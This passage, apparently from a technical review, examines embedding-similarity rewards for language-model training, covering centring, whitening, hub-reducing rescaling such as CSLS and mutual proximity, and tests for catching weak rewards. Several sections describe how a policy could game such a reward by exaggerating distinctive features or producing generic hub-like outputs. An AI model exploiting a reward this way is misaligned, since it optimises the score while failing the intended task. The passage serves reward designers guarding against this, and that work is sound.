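The output that receives it has a cosine of only 0.32 with the reference. Its vector points slightly away from what all the references share and strongly towards what distinguishes this one. The table compares several outputs and includes their scores after centring, which the next subsection explains.

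| Output | Cosine to reference | Cosine to average | Difference | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| On topic, match of 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Match of 1.0, shared part cut to 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Match of 0.6, shared part cut to 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Highest possible difference | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

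A policy can raise its reward without reaching the extreme. An output with a specific match of only 0.6 scores slightly higher than an exact copy if it reduces its shared part from 0.8 to 0.5. In an exam explanation, the policy might do this by piling up one question's technical terms and leaving out the connecting sentences that every explanation contains.

It is unclear whether this happened to Pappone and colleagues. Their reward mostly stayed between 0 and 1, so the difference in cosines mostly stayed below about 0.25. That limit is lower than the difference an exact copy would get if the references have a cosine of 0.6 with the average, but higher if they have a cosine of 0.9, and Pappone and colleagues don't report this cosine. A designer can check for the problem by scoring the references too, because any output that scores higher than its own reference has been rewarded for exaggeration.

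Subtracting only part of the baseline reduces the problem. With half of it subtracted, an exact copy earns a reward of 0.60, and the maximum reward is 0.67, for an output with a cosine of 0.89 to the reference. The on-topic answer then beats the generic one if its match is above 0.17, compared with 0.44 without subtraction. Goal-baseline regularisation, the method for image rewards, avoids overshooting because its reward falls once an image passes the goal.

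### Centring both vectors

Centring subtracts the average embedding $m$ from the output and from the reference, and then takes the cosine:

$$S_{\text{centred}}=\cos(e-m,\ r-m)$$

An exact copy always scores 1 here, and no other output does. To score 1, $e-m$ must point the same way as $r-m$, so $e$ must lie on the ray that starts at $m$ and passes through $r$. Because $m$ is the average of unit vectors that are not all identical, it lies inside the unit sphere, and the ray crosses the sphere's surface only at $r$. The generic output scores 0 because subtracting $m$ leaves nothing specific.

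Unlike GRPO's subtraction of the average score, centring changes the angles between the vectors, so it can change how outputs rank.

A close relative removes each vector's whole component along the mean direction:

$$e'=e-(e\cdot\mu)\,\mu$$

In the example, the cosine between two vectors treated this way equals the specific match $c$, whatever the size of the specific part. A nearly generic output with a shared part of 0.99 would therefore score 1 if its small specific part pointed in the right direction. With ordinary centring, the same output scores 0.60. Centring therefore has an advantage for a reward that tests on fixed texts would not reveal.

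*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) tested both versions on 38 text encoders and about 600 tasks, using a mean estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Removing the component along the mean clearly improved classification for 29 encoders and clearly harmed it for none. For search, it helped 22 and harmed four. Classification tended to improve more for encoders with longer mean embeddings, with a correlation of 0.72. Ren and colleagues deliberately added encoders with long mean embeddings after noticing this pattern, so the counts overstate how often a typical encoder would benefit.

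Encoders with a long average embedding did not always get better at search after correction. Four encoders got worse, and two of them, both from the sentence-T5 family, had average embeddings of length 0.84 and 0.81.

Removing the component beat subtracting the mean on search for 35 of the 38 encoders. Ren and colleagues predicted this because sampling error in the estimated length of the mean affects subtraction but largely cancels when the component is removed. But with 100,000 sentences, the error in the mean has a length of only about 0.003, so something else probably contributed. Sampling error matters more for a small set of references. In the running example, where the specific parts have length 0.6, an average over independent references is off by about 0.06 with 100 references and about 0.01 with 3,000.

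They then compared more aggressive corrections on five encoders. The figures are changes in the average task score, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Length of average | Mean subtracted | Component along mean removed | Mean and top direction removed | Mean and top three removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
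| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

The gains are small, and they may be weak evidence about cosine rewards. All the versions in the table scale the corrected vectors back to length one. When Ren and colleagues subtracted the mean without this scaling, the averages changed by at most about 0.15 points. The scaling doesn't change cosines, so most of the benefit of subtraction must come from tasks that don't use cosines, such as training a classifier on the vectors.

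Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *CASE*, give more direct evidence about cosines. To rate how similar two sentences are in one respect, such as the colour of a dress, they encoded the phrase naming that respect twice, each time with one of the sentences in the prompt. Both vectors then contain the phrase's own meaning, so they subtracted the embedding of the phrase alone before taking the cosine. The subtraction raised the correlation with human ratings for all four encoders tested this way, including from 0.06 to 0.15 for an E5 model and from 0.34 to 0.38 for NV-Embed-v2. When they instead encoded the sentence with the phrase in the prompt, the same subtraction lowered NV-Embed-v2's correlation from 0.22 to 0.17.

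A reward could apply the same idea by subtracting the embedding of the user's prompt, which would remove some of the credit an answer gets for merely staying on topic. The NV-Embed-v2 result is a reason to test any such change on labelled examples first.

Centring doesn't change the variances, so a direction with much higher variance than the others still dominates. It also doesn't remove hubs at the centres of individual clusters, because subtracting the overall average doesn't put each cluster's average at zero. Local scaling addresses these hubs by adjusting distances for how crowded each neighbourhood is.

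### Removing or shrinking dominant directions

In symbols, the method of Mu and Viswanath, which centres the vectors and then deletes the $D$ principal directions $p_1,\dots,p_D$ with the most variance, is

$$x'=(x-m)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left((x-m)\cdot p_i\right)p_i$$

*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to vectors from language models. Mu and Viswanath suggest setting $D$ to about one hundredth of the number of coordinates, or about ten directions for an encoder with 1,024. Their evidence came from word vectors, and the rule seems to remove too many directions for current sentence encoders. In the table from Ren and colleagues, removing three directions never did better than removing one or two, whichever was better, and Parupudi found that removing ten slightly harmed encoders whose vectors were well spread. The deleted directions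 can carry meaning, and a policy gets no reward for getting that meaning right.

Standardising is gentler. It divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$x'_j=\frac{x_j-m_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In the earlier punctuation example, an output with matching punctuation and the wrong meaning scored 0.90, and one with the right meaning scored 0.32. Suppose the punctuation coordinate has a standard deviation of 3, the other two have 1, and all the means are zero. Standardising the coordinates changes the scores to 0.50 and 0.71, so the output with the right meaning now scores higher, although punctuation still affects the scores.

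Standardising corrects rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates, but it can miss a dominant direction spread over several coordinates. For example, if two coordinates always rise and fall together and each has a standard deviation of 1, standardising changes nothing, although all their variance lies along one diagonal.

Whitening finds such diagonals. It rotates the centred vectors to their principal directions and divides each component by the square root of its variance $\lambda_i$:

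$$z_i=\frac{(x-m)\cdot p_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses this form to improve sentence embeddings. A variant called ZCA whitening rotates the result back to the original axes, which doesn't change the cosines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls whitening "simple and effective" and warns that search rankings become nearly random when all cosines exceed 0.7. The warning is too strong, because E5-large gives unrelated texts a cosine of about 0.7 on average and still ranks pairs well.

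Full whitening lowered the average score of every encoder that Ren and colleagues tried, by 5.18 points for E5-large-instruct, probably because it treats all directions as equally informative. Suppose meaning varies along one direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another direction contains only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise starts with a hundredth of the variance of the meaningful direction, and whitening makes the two variances equal.

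The constant $\varepsilon$ limits the amplification, since no component can grow by a factor of more than $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Ren and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to one millionth, which still allows a factor of 1,000. Another safeguard is to keep only some of the whitened dimensions, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) does. Dropping the weakest dimensions removes their noise, along with any meaning they held.

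Whitening helps most when the original space is badly distorted. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) whitened the embeddings of seven models using statistics from Wikipedia text. They mainly studied a test for social bias, but they also measured how well cosines agreed with human ratings of sentence similarity on the STS-B dataset. Five of the models appear below, including two SimCSE encoders, which are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with additional contrastive training.

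| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Correlation with ratings before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.428 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.845 | 0.811 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.840 | 0.786 |

Whitening brought the mean cosine close to zero in all five models, but only GPT-2's similarity scores matched human judgments better afterwards. On single words, whitening also helped BERT and RoBERTa. Ono and colleagues suspect that whitening hurt the SimCSE encoders because its statistics came from Wikipedia, which differs from the text those encoders were tuned on. Ren and colleagues also used Wikipedia statistics, so the same mismatch might explain part of the damage they found.

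### Statistics that do not fit the outputs

Every correction based on a sample assumes that the sample resembles the texts the reward will score. Some mismatches barely change the mean. Ren and colleagues recomputed E5-large-instruct's average embedding on ten languages and found a cosine of 0.973 with the English average. Adding a search instruction to the prompt also changed the average little (0.991), but an instruction to classify the text rotated it by about 30 degrees. A designer who uses a prompt-based encoder should therefore estimate the mean with the same prompt that the reward uses.

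Subtracting a general mean also leaves in place what the references for one task have in common. Suppose the references have an average cosine of 0.64, of which 0.40 comes from a part that all texts share and 0.24 from an orthogonal part specific to exam explanations. Removing only the general part leaves an average cosine of $0.24/0.60=0.40$. A typical exam explanation with no relevant content can then still score $\sqrt{0.40}\approx0.63$ against every reference. Pappone and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the mean from their own data.

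Whitening is dangerous when its estimates come from a small task-specific sample. With 500 references and 1,024 coordinates, at least 525 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, however much real texts vary along them. Whitening with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ multiplies components along those directions by 1,000, so they would dominate the score of almost any new output.

Training adds another mismatch, because the policy's outputs change while the statistics stay fixed. If the reference embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, whitening multiplies differences along it by about 100. When a policy starts writing longer answers, its embeddings might shift by 0.05 along that direction. Whitening turns this into a shift of 5, compared with a typical spread of 1, which can outweigh real differences in content. Centring is less fragile because it doesn't amplify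 anything, but it cannot remove a shift that appears later in training. Recomputing the statistics during training would keep them current, but rewards from different stages would no longer be comparable.

### Training the encoder to spread its outputs

An encoder can also learn to use its space more evenly. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) describes contrastive training in terms of two goals. Alignment means that matching items have nearby embeddings, and uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. A common measure of uniformity, for unit-length embeddings $u$ and $v$ of two random items, is

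$$L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\right]$$

where lower is better and $t$ is often 2. Two identical embeddings then contribute 1 to the average, and two at right angles contribute $e^{-4}\approx0.02$, so training mainly pushes apart pairs that are too close. *GRPO-RM* (2025) names the same two goals for fine-tuning encoders with reinforcement learning. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) applies whitening during training, when the encoder can still adapt to it.

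Points spread evenly over a sphere have no shared direction, dominant directions or hubs, but real encoders only partly achieve this uniformity. In the figures from Ono and colleagues, the SimCSE encoders have about half the mean cosine of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa, which is still far from zero. Their agreement with human ratings is about 0.2 higher than that of the ordinary models, while the largest gain from whitening on that dataset was 0.17, for GPT-2. Greater uniformity may not be the main cause of SimCSE's advantage, because contrastive training also teaches an encoder which sentences should match. The comparison still favours choosing a better encoder over correcting the vectors of a poor one.

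Training an encoder to spread its embeddings evenly works only for texts like those in the training data. An encoder that spreads news articles evenly may crowd a policy's unusual outputs into a small region of the space. Weighting uniformity too heavily in training can also push texts with similar meanings apart.

Of these corrections, only retraining can restore a distinction the encoder has lost, because the others give identical embeddings identical scores. Without a safeguard such as $\varepsilon$, whitening could even enlarge rounding errors in collapsed dimensions until they count as much as real differences in meaning.

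## Neighbour-based scores and how to rescale them

People who evaluate image generators often check whether the generated pictures fall among the near neighbours of real ones. Each real picture has its own limit on what counts as close, so nobody has to choose one threshold for the whole space. Hubs can distort these scores badly. To correct for this, researchers have rescaled distances to account for how crowded the space around each point is, and some of their methods would also work in a similarity reward.

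### Precision, recall, density and coverage

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compares four scores for evaluating a set of generated items against a set of real ones. The scores are based on nearest-neighbour balls, such as a ball around each real item that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest real neighbour.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
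| Precision | Share of generated items inside at least one real item's ball |
| Density | Average number of real items' balls that a generated item falls into, divided by $k$ |
| Recall | Share of real items inside at least one generated item's ball |
| Coverage | Share of real items whose own ball contains at least one generated item |

Precision and density measure how realistic the generated items are, while recall and coverage measure how much of the real variety they reproduce. Naeem and colleagues introduced density and coverage because outliers make precision and recall unreliable. A real outlier has a very large ball, so a generator can get high precision by filling that ball with poor images. In one of their illustrations, precision was 100% and density was 60%.

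A perfect generator, whose outputs follow the same distribution as the real data, has an average density of 1. Its coverage follows from a counting argument. A real item's ball contains no generated items only if the item's $k$ nearest neighbours, real and generated together, are all real. With equally large sets, each neighbour is real about half the time, so

$$\text{expected coverage}\approx1-\frac{1}{2^k}$$

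which is 0.97 for $k=5$. Neither value depends on the number of dimensions, so hubness doesn't change what a perfect generator scores on average for density or coverage. The trouble starts when the generator is imperfect.

### How hubs inflate coverage

The number of real balls that contain an output is the k-occurrence the output would have if it were added to the real dataset. A hub output therefore raises density in proportion to its k-occurrence, and it can cover hundreds of real items by itself.

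The Gaussian data from earlier, with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, gives an extreme case. The centre is about 31.6 from every point, while a typical point's nearest neighbours are about 42 away from it. If a generator produced only the centre, its outputs would fall inside all 10,000 balls. Its precision and coverage would both be 1 and its density would be 2,000, although no real point lies near the centre. Only recall would reveal the problem, because the balls around identical outputs have radius zero, so they contain no real points.

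*Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a similar failure. As the spread of the generated samples grew from 0.2 to 1, their diversity increased but coverage stayed at 1. Coverage then dropped to 0 once the spread exceeded 1. The paper also found density unreliable with 10,000 samples or fewer, even when the two distributions were identical. Rare hubs may explain this, since a few can account for much of the average.

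Regions around antihubs have the opposite problem, because an output there falls into no real item's ball and gets zero precision and density however good it is. A new real item is as likely to be an antihub as the existing ones, so a perfect generator's expected precision is 1 minus the share of antihubs. For DINOv3, where 20 to 26% of images are antihubs at $k=5$, that is only 0.74 to 0.80. If precision were used as a reward, a policy would learn to avoid outputs that resemble a fifth or more of the real data.

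### Inside and outside a sphere

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, showed that the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose the real items lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the generated ones on a sphere of radius $s$ with the same centre. In many dimensions, a generated item is about $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ from each real item, and real items are about $\sqrt2$ apart. Generated items well inside the real sphere ($s<1$) are closer to real items than real items are to each other, so precision is near 1. Precision is near 0 for generated items outside the sphere, so a generator far inside can score better than one only slightly outside.

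An output may become a hub even if the reference set has low hubness, as when the reference points are spread evenly over a sphere and form no hubs among themselves.

Scaling every embedding to length one puts all outputs on the unit sphere, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry. In the running example, where every reference has a cosine of 0.8 with the mean direction, the references lie on a smaller sphere of radius 0.6. The generic output is close to the centre of that sphere, so it is only about 0.63 from every reference, while two typical references are 0.85 apart.

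Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed found the asymmetry in real images too. They changed the contrast of photographs from CelebA and CIFAR-10 and compared them with unaltered ones. Washed-out pictures, at 0.4 times the normal contrast, always got higher precision than pictures at normal or higher contrast. Over-exposed pictures, at twice the normal contrast, got higher recall than the washed-out ones, although the two sets were equally varied.

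Their remedy adds a second version of each score, with the balls drawn around the other set. For precision, this is the share of generated items whose own balls contain a real item. It is near 0 inside the sphere and near 1 outside, which is the opposite of how the first version fails. They therefore take the lower of the two scores, which is low on both sides, and call the results symPrecision and symRecall.

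Salvy and colleagues built a case in which this remedy fails. The real points lie on two spheres, split 60 to 40, and the generated points come from a similar mixture with the radii and proportions swapped. The two sets never overlap, so every score should be 0. In high dimensions, none of the standard scores stayed at 0. SymPrecision and symRecall failed too, because both versions of each score can be wrong at once when there is more than one cluster. In one dimension, symPrecision also gave low scores to generated points with too little spread, although such points fall in the densest part of the real data and should score well.

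Another reason the remedy would be awkward in a reward is that the balls around generated items depend on the other generated items. An output's score would therefore change with whatever else the policy produced.

### Dividing by local distance

A distance of 0.6 means something different for a point whose nearest neighbours are 0.1 away than for one whose nearest neighbours are 0.8 away. Local scaling uses this. Let $\sigma_x$ be the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The rescaled similarity is

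$$\text{LS}(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}\right)$$

A hub has many close neighbours, so its $\sigma$ is small and its similarity to everything falls.

The contextual dissimilarity measure replaces $\sigma_x$ with $\mu_x$, the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, which is more stable:

$$d'(x,y)=\frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mu_x\mu_y}}$$

Jégou and colleagues devised it for image search. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) quotes one of their results. With ordinary distances, the most frequent image appeared among the first ten results 1,062 times, but with the correction no image appeared more than 54 times.

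One pass doesn't make the averages $\mu_x$ equal, because rescaling changes the distances being averaged. The iterative form repeats the averaging and rescaling until the averages are nearly equal across points. Each point $x$ ends up with a single factor $\delta_x$, and the final distance is $d(x,y)\,\delta_x\delta_y$. Schnitzer and colleagues used only the one-pass version because they considered the gains from iterating very minor, but Salvy and colleagues found that iterating made a large difference to hubness. In their tests, ten passes brought every point's average to within 0.17% of the overall mean.

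### Mutual proximity

Schnitzer and colleagues proposed mutual proximity, which looks at the whole dataset instead of each point's immediate surroundings. Two points count as close if few other points are closer to either of them. In a dataset of $n$ points,

$$\text{MP}(x,y)=\frac1n\,\#\{\,j: d(x,j)>d(x,y)\ \text{and}\ d(y,j)>d(x,y)\,\}$$

If a hub is the nearest neighbour of $x$ but many other points are closer to the hub than $x$ is, those points fail the second condition and the score drops. Counting can be slow in a large collection, so a common variant fits a normal distribution to each point's distances and computes the probabilities from it.

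Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate mutual proximity with a tight cluster inside a loose one. Classifying each point by its nearest neighbour was right 96.4% of the time with the original distances and 100% with mutual proximity.

### CSLS and the inverted softmax

Two other methods come from word translation. A program places the vectors of two languages in one space, then translates each word by finding its nearest neighbour in the other language. Hubs are a serious problem here because one Italian word can be the nearest neighbour of many unrelated English ones.

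Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

$$\text{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its $K$ nearest neighbours in the other language, and $r(y)$ is defined likewise for $y$. For a given English word $x$, $r(x)$ is the same for every candidate translation, so of these two terms only $r(y)$ affects the ranking. Conneau and colleagues set $K$ to 10 and got essentially the same results with 5 and 50.

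The inverted softmax, which Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, had proposed slightly earlier, reverses the question. An ordinary softmax estimates how likely $x$ is to translate to $y$. The inverted version estimates how likely $y$ is to translate back to $x$, by comparing $x$ with a sample of other words $x_n$ from the same language:

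$$P(x,y)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\cos(x,y)}}{\sum_n e^{\beta\cos(x_n,y)}}$$

If $y$ is a hub, it has a high cosine with many of the $x_n$, which makes the denominator large and lowers its score. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the best match stands out. Smith and colleagues fit $\beta$ to known translations.

### What rescaling gains on fixed data

Salvy and colleagues compared most of these methods on 17 pairs of dataset and encoder. The figures are averages for lists of five neighbours.

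| Method | Top 1% of points, relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.8 | 20% |
| Scaling to length one | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity (normal approximation) | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling | 4.1 | 5% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| Contextual dissimilarity, one pass | 3.1 | 3% |
| Contextual dissimilarity, iterated | 1.7 | 0% |

The iterated version had the least hubness in all 17 pairs. For methods with a neighbourhood size, Salvy and colleagues chose the size that reduced hubness most, so a designer who picks one in advance might see less improvement. Correction can also increase hubness. Local scaling raised the top-1% figure from 4.4 to 5.5 on ImageNet pictures encoded with DINOv2.

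Lower hubness is useful only if the new neighbours are better ones. The translation results are good evidence on this point, because a dictionary shows which matches are right. Conneau and colleagues matched 1,500 English words against 200,000 words in the other language. The table gives the percentage of English words whose top match was correct.

| Translation from English | Cosine | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
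|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| German | 68.4 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Chinese | 40.6 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 22.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

CSLS improved on plain cosine in every language pair tested. The gains were larger for whole sentences, whose vectors were weighted averages of word vectors. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 66.1% with English sentences as queries and from 53.5% to 69.5% with Italian ones. The inverted softmax usually helped too. In Smith and colleagues' own test, it raised the accuracy of English–Italian word translation from 36.9% to 41.7%.

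CSLS still helps with recent encoders. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that CSLS found correct translations more often than cosine did. But *ADELT* (2023), which matches function names between deep-learning libraries, tested CSLS and did not adopt it.

For sentence encoders, the main evidence comes from Nielsen and Hansen. Their best correction has two stages. The first replaces each coordinate's values with random draws from a normal distribution, keeping their rank order, then scales every vector to length one. The second applies mutual proximity. They trained 540 encoders with different base models, training distances and normalisations, and tested 360 of them on all three datasets. The correction reduced classification errors in every case where the original skewness was above 3. On AG News, it lowered a medium-sized model's error rate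 from 10.9% to 8.8%, below the 9.4% of a larger model without correction.

The correction sometimes did harm when skewness was low. Nielsen and Hansen suspect that in those cases it damages what the encoder has learned more than it helps. Their first stage transformed the training and test texts together, so a text's new vector depended on the other texts in the set. This would need to change for a reward, which could instead store a fixed conversion table for each coordinate.

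Neighbourhood size also matters. When Peter and colleagues applied mutual proximity to their piano descriptions with a neighbourhood size of eight, agreement with expert groupings rose by about 20% for lists of around eight neighbours but fell for shorter lists. The same rescaling could therefore harm a reward that depends only on the single closest reference.

### Extending the correction to generated items

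The iterated method equalises a whole dataset, so running it on real and generated items together would let the generated items change the distances between real ones. Salvy and colleagues designed a version called GICDM to avoid this.

1. Run the iterated method on the real items alone and keep their factors $\delta$.
2. Give each generated item the factor that makes its average distance to its nearest real items equal to the average among real items.
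3. Compare this factor with those of the item's real neighbours. Discard the item if the mismatch is larger than 95% of the mismatches found among real items.
4. Repeat the comparison with a neighbourhood ten times as large, and discard any item that fails either check.

The third step is needed because the second treats every generated item as if it were real, and would pull distant items in. The fourth is needed because, for some combinations of dimension, sample size and neighbourhood size, a point in the empty centre is about as far from real points as they are from one another, so it passes the check. Changing the neighbourhood size prevents this. A discarded item gets zero for realism and counts as covering no real items.

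With GICDM, every score stayed at 0 on the non-overlapping spheres. Salvy and colleagues also ran a set of 30 artificial tests from a 2025 paper by Räisä and colleagues, who had found that every existing score failed at least 40% of their criteria. GICDM raised the number of passes from 18 to 23 for Clipped Density and from 18 to 22 for Clipped Coverage, two recent variants that limit the influence of any one point. However, Salvy and colleagues had changed the pass criterion for one of the tests that improved. It now requires a low score for generated points in the empty centre of high-dimensional Gaussian data, which is reasonable but favours GICDM because it was built to detect such points.

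Human judgements are a more independent check. In an earlier study, volunteers tried to tell real images from generated ones, and their error rate shows how realistic a generator's images are. The table gives the correlation between this error rate and Clipped Density.

| Encoder | Dataset | Without GICDM | With GICDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.80 |
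| DINOv2 | LSUN Bedroom | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| DINOv3 | LSUN Bedroom | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The improvement is larger for DINOv3, which has more hubness. Each correlation covers only 9 to 13 generators, so the smaller differences may not mean much. On a fourth dataset, of faces, no score correlated significantly with human judgement.

GICDM generally made ordinary precision and density agree less with human judgments. Salvy and colleagues attribute this to outliers in the real data. To test the idea, they removed the limit on ball size from Clipped Density, which then failed in the same way. Reducing hubness is therefore not enough if a few outliers still have very large balls.

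Classifier-free guidance makes an image generator follow its label more closely but usually reduces the variety of its outputs. When Salvy and colleagues turned it on for an ImageNet generator, Clipped Coverage rose from 0.64 to 0.83, as if variety had increased. With the GICDM correction, Clipped Coverage fell from 0.79 to 0.55. A policy whose outputs became more typical during training could raise an uncorrected coverage reward in the same way.

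### Rescaling a similarity reward

CSLS is easy to turn into a reward. The policy's output $e$ takes the place of the candidate translation, its reference $r$ takes the place of the query, and a fixed bank of references for other prompts supplies the neighbours. The reference's own term is the same for every output in a group, so GRPO cancels it, leaving

$$R=2\,e\cdot r-\frac1K\sum_{i\in\text{nearest }K}e\cdot r_i$$

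In the running example, the generic output has a cosine of 0.80 with its own reference and with every other one, so its reward is $1.60-0.80=0.80$. The on-topic answer has a cosine of 0.784 with its own reference. Its cosine with unrelated references averages 0.64, and the nearest few in the bank might average 0.68. Its reward is $1.568-0.68=0.888$, so it now ranks above the generic output, reversing the order given by raw cosine.

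The next table applies the other methods to the same outputs. The inverted softmax row assumes 100 references, $\beta=20$ and a cosine of 0.64 with each unrelated reference. The contextual dissimilarity is a distance, so lower is better. It also leaves out the reference's term.

| Score | Generic | On topic | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.80 | 0.784 | 1.00 |
| Contextual dissimilarity, one pass | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 |
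| Mutual proximity | about 0.5 | about 1 | 1 |
| CSLS | 0.80 | 0.888 | 1.32 |
| Inverted softmax | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

All four corrections score the on-topic answer above the generic one, but they would affect a policy's further training differently. Mutual proximity gives the on-topic answer an almost perfect score even though it is mediocre, because no other reference is closer to the answer than its own reference is, and none is closer to that reference than the answer is. Improving the answer further would not increase the reward.

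CSLS subtracts similarity to other references and the inverted softmax divides by it, so both can reward exaggeration, as subtracting the average does. If $K$ covered the whole bank, a copy of the reference would score 1.36 under CSLS, but an output with a cosine of 0.94 to the reference could score 1.44. Contextual dissimilarity avoids this because it multiplies the distance by a factor, so a copy's distance stays at zero.

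GICDM's filter would probably reject the generic output, since it is 0.63 from its nearest references, while references are about 0.80 from theirs. But the filter is also designed to discard at least 5% of outputs that are as good as the references, and a reward of zero for rejected outputs gives a policy no indication of how to improve.

For any of these rewards, the bank must stay fixed and each output's score must not depend on the other outputs. If the neighbours came from the policy's own samples, several similar good answers would form a dense neighbourhood and lower one another's rewards. GICDM meets this condition because it scores each generated item against the real set alone.

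The bank should also cover the task closely, because hubs built around a single concept can survive a correction based on general queries. It should leave out the output's own reference and other references for the same prompt. If the bank contained ten near-copies of the reference, each with a cosine of 0.95 to it, the CSLS reward for an exact copy would fall from 1.32 to 1.05, while the reward for the generic output would stay at 0.80.

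The experiments on CSLS, mutual proximity and GICDM all scored fixed data, so they don't show how a policy would respond to such a reward. The closest example from training is the yes-or-no reward that Baumli and colleagues used to train simulated agents. Before thresholding, it is the inverted softmax with the image as the candidate. It worked in their tests, but the agents had a few well-separated goals and could change only what the camera saw. A language model writing open-ended answers would have far more ways to exploit whatever the correction missed.

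## Testing a similarity reward and comparing it with other judges

A designer can find many weaknesses in a similarity reward before training starts, because the encoder is frozen and scoring a few hundred texts takes little compute. The tests below need only a sample of prompts with references and some outputs from the starting policy. The last test should continue during training. The alarm levels are rules of thumb.

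| Test | What to compute | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | Score of one fixed text against every reference | It beats the policy's own outputs on average, or on many prompts |
| Shuffled references | Share of outputs that score higher with their own reference than with another prompt's | Close to one half |
| Corrupted answers | Share of answers that score lower after a negation, a deletion or a changed number | Close to one half, or below it |
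| Spread of scores | Standard deviation within each group, compared with rounding and paraphrase noise | Noise makes up much of the spread |
| Neighbour counts | Number of unrelated references that have the output among their $k$ nearest neighbours | The average climbs well above $k$ |

### Constant outputs and shuffled references

The constant output could be an empty reply, a refusal, a stock phrase from the policy's own outputs or the reference closest to the average. Its average score across all prompts can hide the risk, because under GRPO the constant only has to beat other outputs for the same prompt. A designer can add the constant to each sampled group and calculate its advantage. If the advantage is positive on average, training would tend to make that text more probable whenever the policy sampled it. A short list of candidates will miss the meaningless hub texts that outscore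 human captions, so a stricter test searches for a high-scoring text on half the references and checks it on the other half.

Xu and colleagues ran a test much like the shuffle on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They replaced each text with one written for a different task and measured the change as

$$d=\frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma'^2+\sigma^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original scores, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are those after the change. On one set of classroom peer reviews, BERTScore did not fall at all ($d=+0.06$, with a 95% interval of ±0.19). It fell by 0.86 to 2.36 on the summaries and answers, so it could at least tell which task those texts belonged to.

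Passing this test is not enough, because a policy's outputs are usually on topic. On a set of medical answers, BERTScore fell by 1.98 when the answer was replaced with one to another question, but by only 0.11 when every second sentence was removed.

Metrics that also take the prompt as input need a second swap, which replaces the prompt (the source text, in translation) instead of the reference. In Gain and colleagues' experiment, replacing the reference lowered COMET's score 10.4 times as much as replacing the source, and the reference had the larger effect in 99.5% of the examples. The ratio was 1.5 for XCOMET-XXL. For Google's MetricX-24 it averaged 1.3, with 1.7 for translation into English and about 1.0 for translation out of English.

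A plain similarity reward is not sensitive to the source because its calculation doesn't include the prompt. Any mistake or arbitrary choice in the reference therefore becomes part of the target. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If "his" refers to Mohan in the reference translation, a faithful translation that keeps the ambiguity can receive a lower reward.

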